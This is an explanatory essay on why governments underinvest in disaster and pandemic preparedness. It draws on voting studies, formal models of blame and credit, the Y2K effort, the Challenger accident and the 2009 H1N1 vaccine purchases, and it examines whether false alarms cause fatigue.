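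Information about costs and benefits had only a small effect on support for preparedness. Some respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave about $5 million more of the $100 million to preparedness than people who had not read this. In another experiment, respondents considered a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. Cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support by less than five points on a 100-point scale. Many people evidently weren't weighing costs against benefits very closely.

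People who had lived through a disaster were not clearly more willing to pay for preparedness, whether the researchers relied on people's own accounts or on damage records for their counties. More patient people were somewhat more willing. These results weaken the hope that survivors will form a lasting constituency for preparedness, but they also suggest that support doesn't depend on having suffered. *The Moral Foundations of Preparedness*, a 2024 preprint, finds that people who put more weight on care and fairness are more supportive of federal preparedness spending.

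### Can both sides be right?

The election results and the surveys are compatible if voters favour prevention but rarely learn who paid for it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Healy and Malhotra had listed it among the possibilities.

Several findings are consistent with the idea that voters fail to reward prevention because they don't notice it. Voters supported prevention when a survey told them about a governor's record and when a project appeared on their ballot paper. In the county data, where they had to find out about preparedness spending for themselves, they did not reward it. There was also very little spending to notice. Excluding firefighting grants, it never exceeded $1.59 per American over the three years before any of the five elections. People who receive a relief cheque, by contrast, know that the government has acted.

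Credit is also hard to assign because federal money often pays for projects that states or cities carry out. However, Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't significantly reward governors for federal disaster spending either. Wehde and Nowlin, in *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, found that residents of the South Atlantic and Gulf coasts assigned governments only limited responsibility for hurricane preparedness. People who think households are mainly responsible for preparing have little reason to reward a president for it.

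Voters who know little about preparedness may judge it by party loyalty. In Change Research's July 2026 poll, *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, 63% of Republicans but only 11% of Democrats expressed confidence in the federal government's readiness for disasters. Both groups were judging the same government, so many respondents were probably rating the administration rather than its readiness.

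Voters didn't reward even the largest preparedness projects. This counts against the explanation that they simply hadn't heard about preparedness, because they should have heard about some of the largest projects. But a big project can still be obscure, and Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage.

FEMA's Project Impact is a rough test of whether voters reward visible preparedness. It involved local businesses and community leaders, so people were more likely to hear about it. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' share of the presidential vote was 1.9% more favourable to them in Project Impact counties than in others. This is consistent with voters rewarding preparedness when they know about it, but FEMA chose the communities, which may have been moving towards the Democrats for other reasons.

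Alternatively, people may sincerely prefer prevention but not care enough about it to change their vote, which would explain much of the same evidence. In a survey about disasters, nothing else competes for their attention, but in an election they also care about the economy, taxes and their party. A family that has just received a cheque has a much stronger reason to remember disaster policy. Because the cheque both informs people and enriches them, the county data fit both explanations.

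In a field experiment, researchers could tell randomly chosen voters, shortly before a real election, what the incumbent had spent on preparedness, and then see whether this changed how they voted. Neither Healy and Malhotra nor Gilens and colleagues did this. Until someone does, the safest reading is that most Americans approve of prevention, but this approval has seldom won votes for the people who provide it.

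### What legislators believe

Politicians may weaken preparedness further by misreading the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. Yet legislators tended to think their constituents cared more about relief. They also said they responded less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief, so correcting their beliefs might not be enough.

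Politicians may misperceive public opinion partly because they aren't curious about it. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment and concludes that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion and misperceive it as a result.

But legislators who misjudge public opinion may still be right about what wins elections. If they have seen colleagues win votes with relief and gain nothing from flood defences, they can reasonably favour relief, regardless of the polls. Their belief may also sustain itself, because politicians who expect no credit for preparedness have little reason to publicise it, and voters can't give them credit for work they don't hear about.

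News coverage may help break this circle. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment by Megan Mullin and Kathy Hansen, who told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs, even though these required a substantial tax increase.

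## Why officials get no credit for disasters that do not happen

Even a voter who follows preparedness closely may not be able to tell whether it worked. Suppose health officials trace and isolate the first cases of a new disease, and no epidemic follows. They may have stopped one, or the disease may never have been able to spread far. Some precautions leave evidence that they worked, such as water standing against a flood wall, but many don't. *The Curse of Intangibility*, a paper in progress that Todd Cherry co-wrote, calls an outcome intangible when people can't observe it directly, can't distinguish it from noise or can't trace it to a cause. An epidemic that never happened can meet all three conditions.

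Precautions look less necessary the better they work, an effect often called the preparedness paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Hardly anyone credits the treaty for the skin cancers it prevented.

### How success can lose support

People may even turn against a policy because it succeeded. *A Model of Crisis Management* (Li and Zhou, 2020) describes a threat that is either mild or severe. A mild threat does no harm whatever the government does. The government knows the threat is severe but can't convince the public. People judge the response only after seeing the outcome and revising their view of the threat.

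Some invented numbers show how this works. People start out thinking that the threat is equally likely to be mild or severe. Against a severe threat, a strong response prevents disaster 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. A disaster would cost 100, and the strong response costs 23 more than the weak one. At first people favour the strong response, because its expected benefit is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) × 100 = 25. Now suppose the government chooses it and no disaster follows. By Bayes' rule, the public's estimate that the threat was severe falls to

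(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

At 44%, the expected benefit is about 22, which is less than the cost, so people decide that the government overreacted. If it had chosen the weak response and disaster had followed, they would have blamed it for doing too little.

In this example, the strong response wins approval only when it fails, which is 20% of the time, while the weak one wins approval when it succeeds by luck, which is 30% of the time. A government that cares only about approval will choose the weak response, even though its expected cost against a severe threat is 70, compared with 43 for the strong one.

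In this model, the public doesn't treat a strong response as a sign that the government knows something about the threat. That seems too cynical for many countries, but Li and Zhou found that relaxing the assumption didn't change their main result except in an extreme case. They also say a government can still get credit if another country later faces the same threat, responds weakly and suffers for it, because the first government can then point to the difference.

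### Fox and Van Weelden's model

Li and Zhou assume that people can see what the government did. Preparedness is often less visible, since few voters know whether an agency has kept its epidemiologists in practice. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker whose precautions nobody else can observe. The policymaker can work on preventing a possible crisis or on things that benefit people if no crisis comes. A "principal", which could be the electorate, can't observe the policymaker's ability either, so it has to infer ability from results before deciding whether to keep the policymaker in office.

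If the crisis would be catastrophic, the principal is better off when the policymaker works on prevention. But if the crisis is rare enough, a policymaker who wants to stay in office neglects prevention and works on whatever will look good if no crisis happens.

A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Half of all officials are competent, but none knows which half they are in. Each spends a four-year term focusing on either everyday services or disaster prevention.

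| | Concentrates on services | Concentrates on prevention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that services go well, able official | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that services go well, less able official | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that a crisis, if it comes, becomes a disaster | 80% | 20% |

Voters assume that officials concentrate on services. When services go well, voters raise their estimate of the chance that the official is able from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%, and when services go badly, they lower it to about 38%. A replacement would have a 50% chance of being able, so voters keep an official only when services go well. We also assume that an official always loses the job after a disaster.

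Suppose that a crisis has a 2% chance of occurring each year. The chance that it falls within a four-year term is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, so about 92% of officials who neglect prevention finish the term without a crisis exposing it. Suppose also that, without a crisis, an official who concentrates on services has a 60% chance of keeping the job and one who concentrates on prevention has a 50% chance, and that a crisis cuts those chances by 80% and 20% respectively. The official who concentrates on services is then more likely to keep the job, with a probability of 0.6 × (1 − 0.08 × 0.8), or about 56%, compared with 0.5 × (1 − 0.08 × 0.2), or about 49%, for the one who concentrates on prevention.

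The size of the disaster matters a great deal to the public, but it doesn't enter that calculation because an official can lose the job only once. If a term of good services has a value of 1 and a disaster does harm of 100, prevention avoids an expected loss of 4.8 and gives up only 0.1 in services. Yet the official would switch to prevention only if the chance of a crisis were above about 26% per term, or 7% a year. The country also faces the risk for much longer than any official does. Over 50 years, a 2% yearly risk means a 64% chance of at least one crisis.

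If voters could observe prevention, they could make re-election depend on it without waiting for a crisis. Longer terms would help less, because even over eight years the chance of the crisis is only about 15%.

Voters may not reward prevention even when they can see the spending. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) modelled politicians whose motives are hidden from voters. Fully rational voters in their model re-elect incumbents who they know are spending too little on prevention, and would punish incumbents who spent more. This might happen if, for example, voters suspect that a new levee is mainly a favour to a contractor. To reward a precaution, voters would then need to know that it is worth having as well as that it exists.

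A warning can also damage an official's reputation. In Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, officials receive private information about a risk, and voters judge their competence by whether events bear out what they said. An official who warns of a disaster that has less than an even chance of occurring during the term will probably look wrong, so the safer choice is to act as if the risk were low. Benoît and Dubra apply this to New Orleans, where the historical chance of a Category 5 hurricane was 2.4% in four years and 4.7% in eight. They describe the failure to strengthen the levees as a rational bet for the government and a poor one for the city. (Hurricane Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by the time it reached land, so the odds of a storm that could flood the city were worse than these figures suggest.)

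Guaranteed re-election would remove officials' reason to hide a warning. But as Benoît and Dubra point out, it would also leave them no reason to put effort into finding out about the risk.

### The year-2000 problem

The year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is a useful test because governments prepared, nothing terrible happened, and people have argued ever since about whether the work was necessary. Early programmers had saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate wages, interest or benefits. People also worried about the chips embedded in lifts, power stations and chemical plants.

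The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House effort, said in an interview published by the US Department of State, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that he thought the world total was about $200 billion. The economist John Quiggin cites a figure as high as $500 billion in *The Y2K scare* (2005).

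The failures were mostly small. Some Medicare payments arrived late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and several places had trouble with their emergency phone lines. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, lists a video shop that charged a late fee of $91,250, as if the tape had been borrowed in 1900. The more alarming cases included a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

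Countries that had done much less to prepare for Y2K got through about as well. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Nextgov reported that Russia's defence ministry skipped line-by-line code checks because it had run out of time. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around New Year, but neither country suffered serious disruption. Small businesses that hadn't prepared also had few problems.

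Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. In his view, organisations should have repaired their most critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed. Defenders of the spending have several replies:

- **Some countries had less to fix.** Koskinen pointed out that many power and telephone systems abroad were not digital. That is convincing for poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, which had computers everywhere.
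- **Late starters learned from early ones.** It took about a year of testing to establish that lifts were safe, and after that nobody else had to worry about them. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait and learn too. Any one country could have, but somebody had to do the testing.
- **Many failures went unreported.** The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, although news services had found many in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that people abroad were embarrassed, according to the Deseret News. This probably hid a lot of minor faults, but a country can't easily hide the collapse of its banks.
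- **Private companies spent heavily too.** Stephen Horn, who led the House of Representatives' oversight of the problem, argued that company boards would never have allowed the waste of hundreds of millions of dollars, as Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports. But managers, like officials, may have been protecting themselves.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped without repairs, leaving it unable to pay its staff. If that is even roughly right, large organisations with old software had to do a lot of work in advance. The case for checking everything else was much weaker. Experts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but by late 1999 testing suggested a rate of 0.001%. Italy's experience is good evidence that the last part of the spending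 achieved little, but it does little to show that the banks could have done nothing.

An agency could have gathered better evidence by keeping unrepaired copies of a sample of its programs, setting their clocks forward and counting how many failed. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of Y2K policy afterwards. Australia, which had spent an estimated A$12 billion, produced a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits.

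### When blame works

Governments spent a fortune on the Y2K effort, although most people couldn't see the threat. This does not necessarily contradict Fox and Van Weelden, because everyone knew the date. Whoever was in charge at the end of 1999 was certain, rather than 8% likely, to have their preparations tested, and couldn't leave the problem to a successor.

Officials and managers also knew who would get the blame. Koskinen remarked that after a major failure, nobody could have defended themselves by pointing to the money they had saved. Quiggin criticises the same incentive. People who argued for waiting would have gained little if they were right and risked blame or a lawsuit if they were wrong, whereas people who argued for repairing everything risked almost nothing, because they could always attribute a quiet New Year to the repairs. Blame avoidance, or choosing what protects oneself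 from criticism over what does the most good, can therefore produce too much preparation as well as too little. It favours preparation when a failure would come soon and have an obvious culprit, and neither is true of a pandemic of unknown date.

Blame is also erratic. Li and Zhou note that neither Woodrow Wilson in 1918 nor Dwight Eisenhower in 1957 paid for a poor response to pandemic influenza. Gerald Ford did face ridicule in 1976, for a highly publicised campaign against a strain that turned out to be less deadly than expected. (Governments met similar criticism after H1N1 in 2009.)

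Still, voters who punish leaders after a disaster may be reasoning well. Many political scientists have treated voting against an incumbent because of a hurricane as irrational, but *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) argues that a hurricane reveals how well the incumbent had prepared. Suppose that 70% of incumbents are competent, compared with 50% of challengers. Without a hurricane, voters learn nothing new and re-elect every incumbent. After a hurricane, they see who had prepared and re-elect only the competent 70%. Incumbents therefore lose votes on average when hurricanes strike, even if no voter blames them for the weather.

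This depends on disasters making competence easier to see, which they don't always do. Ashworth and colleagues write the outcome that voters observe as

g = (θ − ω)ᵏ + ε

where θ is the incumbent's quality, ω is the severity of the disaster and ε is luck. Suppose that good incumbents have θ = 1.5 and bad ones θ = 1. If k is ½, the gap between their results grows from about 0.22 in calm times to 0.46 in a disaster of severity 0.9, so voters can tell them apart more easily. If k is 1½, the gap shrinks from about 0.84 to 0.43, as it might when a storm overwhelms good and bad defences alike. Only when k is exactly 1 does the disaster make no difference to what voters learn. Nobody has a good independent estimate of k, so a fall in the incumbent's vote after a disaster doesn't settle whether voters are rational.

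None of this protects preparedness in a quiet period, because the unprepared incumbents in the hurricane example all keep their jobs until a storm arrives. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters do not reward preparedness is consistent with voters being rational. If they are, giving them better information would be more useful than urging them to think harder.

### Audits, scores and near misses

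An audit can find some weaknesses before a disaster exposes them. After Katrina, a review by the Army Corps of Engineers found that the Corps had designed New Orleans's defences for a relatively weak hurricane and had not responded to years of warnings to plan for a stronger one. An outside auditor could have established all of that before the storm. Quiggin wants auditors to look for waste too. An auditor who sometimes concludes that a precaution is unnecessary should be more believable when defending one. Quiggin also suggests giving somebody the formal job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once argued against proposed saints.

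Published scores make it easier for outsiders to compare agencies. During the Y2K effort, Horn issued quarterly report cards on the readiness of federal agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, took action against brokers who failed to report how ready they were. The Senate committee praised both, and they probably helped. But the agencies also had a fixed deadline and plenty of money, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the scores. Pandemic readiness is harder to score because no one can test it by setting a clock forward, as they could for Y2K, and the traditional measures proved a poor guide to COVID-19.

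A poorly designed score could even make preparedness worse. In Fox and Van Weelden's model, officials work on whatever the public can see, so a score that counts masks but not trained nurses would encourage them to buy masks instead of training nurses.

Near-miss reporting addresses a different problem. A long run without accidents makes people careless. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle, and some estimates put the risk of catastrophe as low as 1 in 100,000. The record couldn't support an estimate that low, because a run of 24 successes would occur almost half the time even if each launch carried a 3% risk. Benoît and Dubra show that even people who update their beliefs correctly will tend to take less care as such a run continues, and that those who began with less information will relax more than the experts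 think they should. Near-miss reports would let them learn from faults that were caught in time, as well as from successes.

Officials can also draw the wrong lesson when a disaster does not happen. Before the Challenger accident, engineers had found damage to the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA had treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the risk was acceptable.

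## Alarm fatigue after the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster that does less harm than experts feared. In 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) spread around the world, and governments bought vaccine for a much deadlier pandemic than the one that occurred. A common claim is that this apparent false alarm made them slower to prepare for Ebola and COVID-19. Alarm fatigue is a plausible explanation, but governments were also cutting budgets after the financial crisis, and either would have led to many of the same cuts.

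### The first estimates

Laboratories confirmed the first H1N1 cases in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Health officials had spent years planning for a different virus, H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Early news from Mexico seemed to fit their fears. Of 899 hospital patients there, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. These figures appear in *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the official review of the World Health Organization's conduct, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine.

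The Mexican figures imply about 24 deaths, or nearly 3% of the hospital patients. But nobody knew how many people had caught the virus and stayed at home. If one infected person in 100 went to hospital, the death rate among everyone infected would have been about 0.03%.

In August 2009, American presidential advisers described a scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 people would die in the United States, about five times the later estimates of the death toll. The UK's chief medical officer warned that up to 65,000 people could die, according to The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response*. By March 2010 the UK had recorded 457 deaths.

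The British figure was a planning scenario, but many people took it for a forecast. The official review of the UK response, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), found that the term "reasonable worst case" had caused confusion. Planners had set each parameter to a reasonable worst value, which made the combination much less likely than any one of them. If three independent parameters each had a 1-in-10 chance of being that bad, the chance of all three being that bad would be 1 in 1,000.

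### The declaration and the vaccine orders

WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009 by raising its alert to Phase 6, the highest level. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, not how severe it was. However, WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then changed some of its web pages without explanation, so critics suspected that it had loosened the definition of a pandemic.

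The declaration triggered advance-purchase agreements, contracts that entitled governments to a share of a manufacturer's vaccine output. The UK had signed two in 2007, with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter, which let it buy from 30 million to 132 million doses. Hine found that on 11 May ministers opted to buy enough for the whole population, before officials had set out the full options. The scientific advice on coverage dated from 2007 and concerned a stockpile against bird flu. Nobody asked the government's behavioural scientists how many people would accept the vaccine.

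In October 2009, trials showed that people needed only one dose of the vaccine, not the two that experts had expected. Baxter had agreed to a break clause in its contract with the UK, but GSK had refused one. The UK had ordered 90 million doses from GSK, including 30 million in case production fell short, and GSK did not agree until April 2010 to reduce the order to just under 35 million. More than 30 million doses were probably left over, according to the BBC's *Swine flu vaccine contracts 'lacked get out clauses'*.

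France had even more trouble finding people to vaccinate. It planned special vaccination centres for 75% of the population and kept family doctors out of the campaign until January 2010, when the epidemic was over. Only 8.5% of the population got the vaccine. According to a French Senate report on the national audit court's findings, France used about 6 million of the 44 million doses it bought, lost 2.7 million, and destroyed or expected to destroy about 20 million.

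| | France | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine doses ordered | 94 million | 90 million from GSK, plus Baxter's |
| Doses bought in the end | 44 million | Just under 35 million from GSK, plus Baxter's |
| Cost | €700–760 million in total | £587 million for the response and £655 million for preparedness |
| Recorded deaths | 342 | 457 |

The British total of £1.2 billion overstates the cost of the alarm because it includes preparedness spending on drugs and masks that the government kept for a future pandemic.

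Hine judged the response proportionate and accepted the argument that the vaccine was an insurance policy against a severe virus. That is a good reason to buy vaccine, but not necessarily two doses for everyone. The French auditors thought their government could have cancelled 65 million doses instead of 50 million and still kept a reasonable margin. They also criticised the government for waiting about six weeks to act after it was clear that one dose would be enough.

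### Was it a false alarm?

The pandemic killed many more people than were recorded. Later estimates of deaths worldwide ranged from 105,700 to 395,600, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, an article about Fineberg's views five years on. That toll is similar to that of a fairly mild flu season, but the victims were much younger, so they lost more years of life. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65. Compared with a typical season, the risk of death was about seven times as high for children and 12 times as high for working-age adults. "Less severe than feared" is therefore a better description than "false alarm", although the public's impression may matter more for fatigue than the death toll.

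Some critics accused WHO of misconduct as well as error. In June 2010, the *BMJ* investigation *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) revealed that scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from their guidance. WHO had never publicly disclosed these ties. Gerd Gigerenzer, an expert on risk communication, told the journalists that WHO's estimate of 2 billion likely cases had no scientific basis, and that the problem was that WHO had not communicated uncertainty at all.

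The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, held its own inquiry. Flynn (2010), the British MP who led it, argued in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* that the response had distorted public health priorities. The Council's parliamentary assembly backed a critical resolution by 60 votes to one, with one abstention (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances*, 2010). WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had ever entered her decisions (Mara, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, 2010).

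Fineberg's committee interviewed WHO staff, advisers and companies, read internal documents, and found no evidence of commercial influence. It noted that WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the virus was plainly spreading in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to sell vaccine. WHO chose the committee's members but gave them full access to these documents, and the committee criticised WHO on many other points. WHO had no consistent measure of severity. It kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret until August 2010, when it emerged that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. It also stopped holding regular press conferences on the pandemic after declaring Phase 6, just when people needed to hear that most cases were mild.

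The case for corruption is weak, then, and the case for poor disclosure and poor communication is strong. Either could have damaged trust.

### Fatigue or austerity?

#### French masks

France's mask stocks fell from about 1.7 billion in 2009 to about 100 million usable ones in 2019, according to the French Senate's inquiry into COVID-19. Some of these masks were FFP2 respirators, which protect the wearer and have an expiry date. The state ordered 408 million FFP2 respirators in July 2009, received the last in 2011, and then stopped buying them. It still had 380 million in 2013, but destroyed nearly all of them between 2014 and 2016 as they expired, leaving 700,000.

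Officials justified this by citing 2011 expert advice that recommended FFP2 masks for fewer uses, and a 2013 policy that made employers responsible for protecting their own staff. Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020), the senators who led the inquiry, point out in *Santé publique* that neither document called for ending the national stock. According to the Senate's full report, the real aim may have been partly to save money. The timing is also consistent with alarm fatigue, since the question of what to stockpile came up soon after the 2009 pandemic.

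The evidence that budget pressure emptied France's stores of surgical masks is considerably better than the evidence for fatigue, which is weak. France still had over 700 million of the masks at the start of 2018, more than eight years after the H1N1 scare. Then 613 million failed to meet a newer quality standard, and the director general of health ordered only 50 million replacements, plus another 50 million if the budget allowed. The health minister did not know about this decision, and the inquiry could find no real reason for it except cost. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Xavier Bertrand, health minister before and after the 2009 pandemic, also blamed the power of the finance ministry.

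#### WHO's outbreak staff

Lawrence Gostin and Eric Friedman found that WHO lost nearly two-thirds of its emergency response unit after a $500 million budget cut in May 2011 (Medical Xpress, 2015). Its Africa office lost nine of its 12 emergency specialists. Also in May 2011, Fineberg's committee published its warning that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

The journalist Sheri Fink said in an interview with the radio station WWNO (2014) that WHO had cut its staff by about 16% overall, but by about 35% in the departments that dealt with outbreaks. If those departments had started with 100 people, an average cut would have eliminated 16 jobs, but they lost 35. General austerity can therefore account for roughly 16 of the lost jobs, and WHO's choice of where to cut accounts for the other 19.

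WHO cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million to $228 million and raised its budget for chronic diseases by $54 million, according to Scientific American's *World Health Agency Gets a Grip on Its Budget*. This was not necessarily a reaction to H1N1, because experts had long complained that chronic diseases got too little of the budget. The embarrassment of 2009 may have made outbreak work an easier target, but the figures are only weak evidence of fatigue, even though they are good evidence of a change in priorities.

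#### The Ebola declaration

In 2009, WHO declared H1N1 an international emergency within days of the first confirmed cases. It declared one for West Africa's Ebola epidemic in August 2014, about five months after health authorities had recognised the outbreak. Critics had accused WHO of exaggerating the H1N1 threat, which might well have made it hesitate over Ebola.

In *World Health Organization and emergency health*, however, Checchi and colleagues attribute the delay to fear of the political and economic consequences for the affected countries. WHO had also declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, so it had not become unwilling to declare emergencies in general. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and mostly rural, which gave officials another reason to expect this one to end by itself. The evidence that fatigue caused the delay is therefore weak too.

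#### Early 2020

The claim that fatigue slowed the response to COVID-19 is the hardest to test. France's health ministry began raising its alert level on 2 January 2020, three weeks before the country's first confirmed cases, which does not look like indifference to warnings. The delay came later, when the government did not activate its crisis unit for coordinating ministries until 17 March, the day the national lockdown began.

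Deroche and colleagues blame poor coordination, a change of health minister in February and too much central control. They also found that officials had not expected to need mass testing because they were thinking of influenza. That focus on influenza may be a legacy of 2009, but it is an example of preparing for the wrong disease rather than of alarm fatigue.

#### Vaccination

Public behavior may be the clearest sign of fatigue. In France, seasonal flu vaccination among people entitled to a free dose fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% a year later, and it stayed low. Budget cuts can't easily explain the drop, because the vaccine was still free. But in 2010 doctors in Finland and Sweden began to link Pandemrix, GSK's pandemic vaccine, to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. Some people may therefore have turned against vaccination because they feared side effects, rather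 than because they thought officials had exaggerated the danger.

### The 1976 campaign

The United States had a similar episode a generation earlier. In early 1976, a swine flu infected up to about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

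The virus never spread beyond the base, but the campaign went ahead in October and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The government suspended it in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later research estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 cases in total.

Fineberg had studied the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign long before he reviewed WHO's response to the 2009 pandemic. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt concluded that officials had decided more than they needed to, too early. Making the vaccine in the spring was a reasonable precaution, but the decision to give it to everyone could have waited until the virus appeared somewhere else. By making both decisions at once, officials left themselves no natural point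 at which to reconsider.

The 1976 vaccination campaign damaged careers. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), lost his job in early 1977, the kind of penalty that Benoît and Dubra's model predicts for officials whose warnings do not come true. There is less evidence of lasting damage to the public's response. In 2009 the United States again offered vaccine to the whole population, and about a quarter of Americans took it, roughly three times the French share. By then, though, many Americans were too young to remember the 1976 campaign.

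### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Tornado warnings provide better data on alarm fatigue than pandemics do because there are thousands of them. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, with no tornado following in the area.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties in US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with how often recent warnings in the area had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is substantial evidence of harm, and it is based on actual casualties rather than what people say they would do. But the study did not measure how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties.

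Surveys of responses to tornado warnings are less consistent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the American Southeast and found no such relationship. Respondents had little idea how often their local warnings were false, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would take shelter.

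Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, also found little effect when they interviewed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. Many had received evacuation orders for the first, Bertha, which did less damage than expected in some places. That experience had little influence on whether they left for the second, Fran, less than two months later.

Laboratory experiments can control the number of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both decisions and compliance with the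 advice.

These studies suggest that false alarms can weaken people's response to later warnings, but not always, and sometimes only slightly. The findings apply only loosely to pandemics. A tornado warning sends people to the basement for a few minutes and may come several times a year, while a pandemic alarm can cost billions and may come once in a generation. The studies also concern households, and none tested whether a finance ministry becomes less willing to pay for masks after an expensive scare.

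### When an unneeded alarm is the right decision

An alarm that proves unneeded may still have been correct. Let p be the chance of disaster, B the loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting. A government that wants to minimise expected losses should act when

p × B > C

If acting costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, the government breaks even by acting when the chance of disaster is 5%. Acting on 20 such alarms would cost $20 billion and, on average, prevent one $20 billion disaster, while the other 19 alarms would prove unneeded. If each threat had a 10% chance instead, acting on 20 alarms would prevent two disasters and $40 billion in losses on average, so the policy would be clearly worthwhile even though 18 alarms proved unneeded.

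Bad luck can make a good policy look absurd. If each alarm has a 10% chance of being needed, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 will be. A few unneeded alarms, or a few AI forecasts that came too early, are therefore weak evidence that the danger was never there.

Fatigue belongs in the calculation as an extra cost. Suppose that an unneeded alarm does damage T by weakening the response to later warnings. The government should then act when

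p × B > C + (1 − p) × T, or p > (C + T)/(B + T)

If T is $1 billion, the threshold rises from 5% to 2/21, or about 9.5%. Fatigue therefore justifies being more selective about alarms, but not waiting until disaster is likely.

Deroche and colleagues calculate that rebuilding France's stock to a billion surgical masks in 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. Ignoring storage costs and the lives at stake, the purchase was worth making if the chance of needing the masks before they expired exceeded 27/450, or 6%. Sharma and colleagues report an estimate of a 20% chance per decade of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. If the masks lasted five years, that estimate would put the chance of needing them at about 11%.

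Hine recommended that ministers choose early in a pandemic between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely outcome. On this account, neither is quite right, because preparing for the most likely outcome ignores a 10% chance of catastrophe and preparing for the worst case treats that chance as a certainty. Ministers need estimates of how likely each outcome is, however rough.

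### Warning without losing trust

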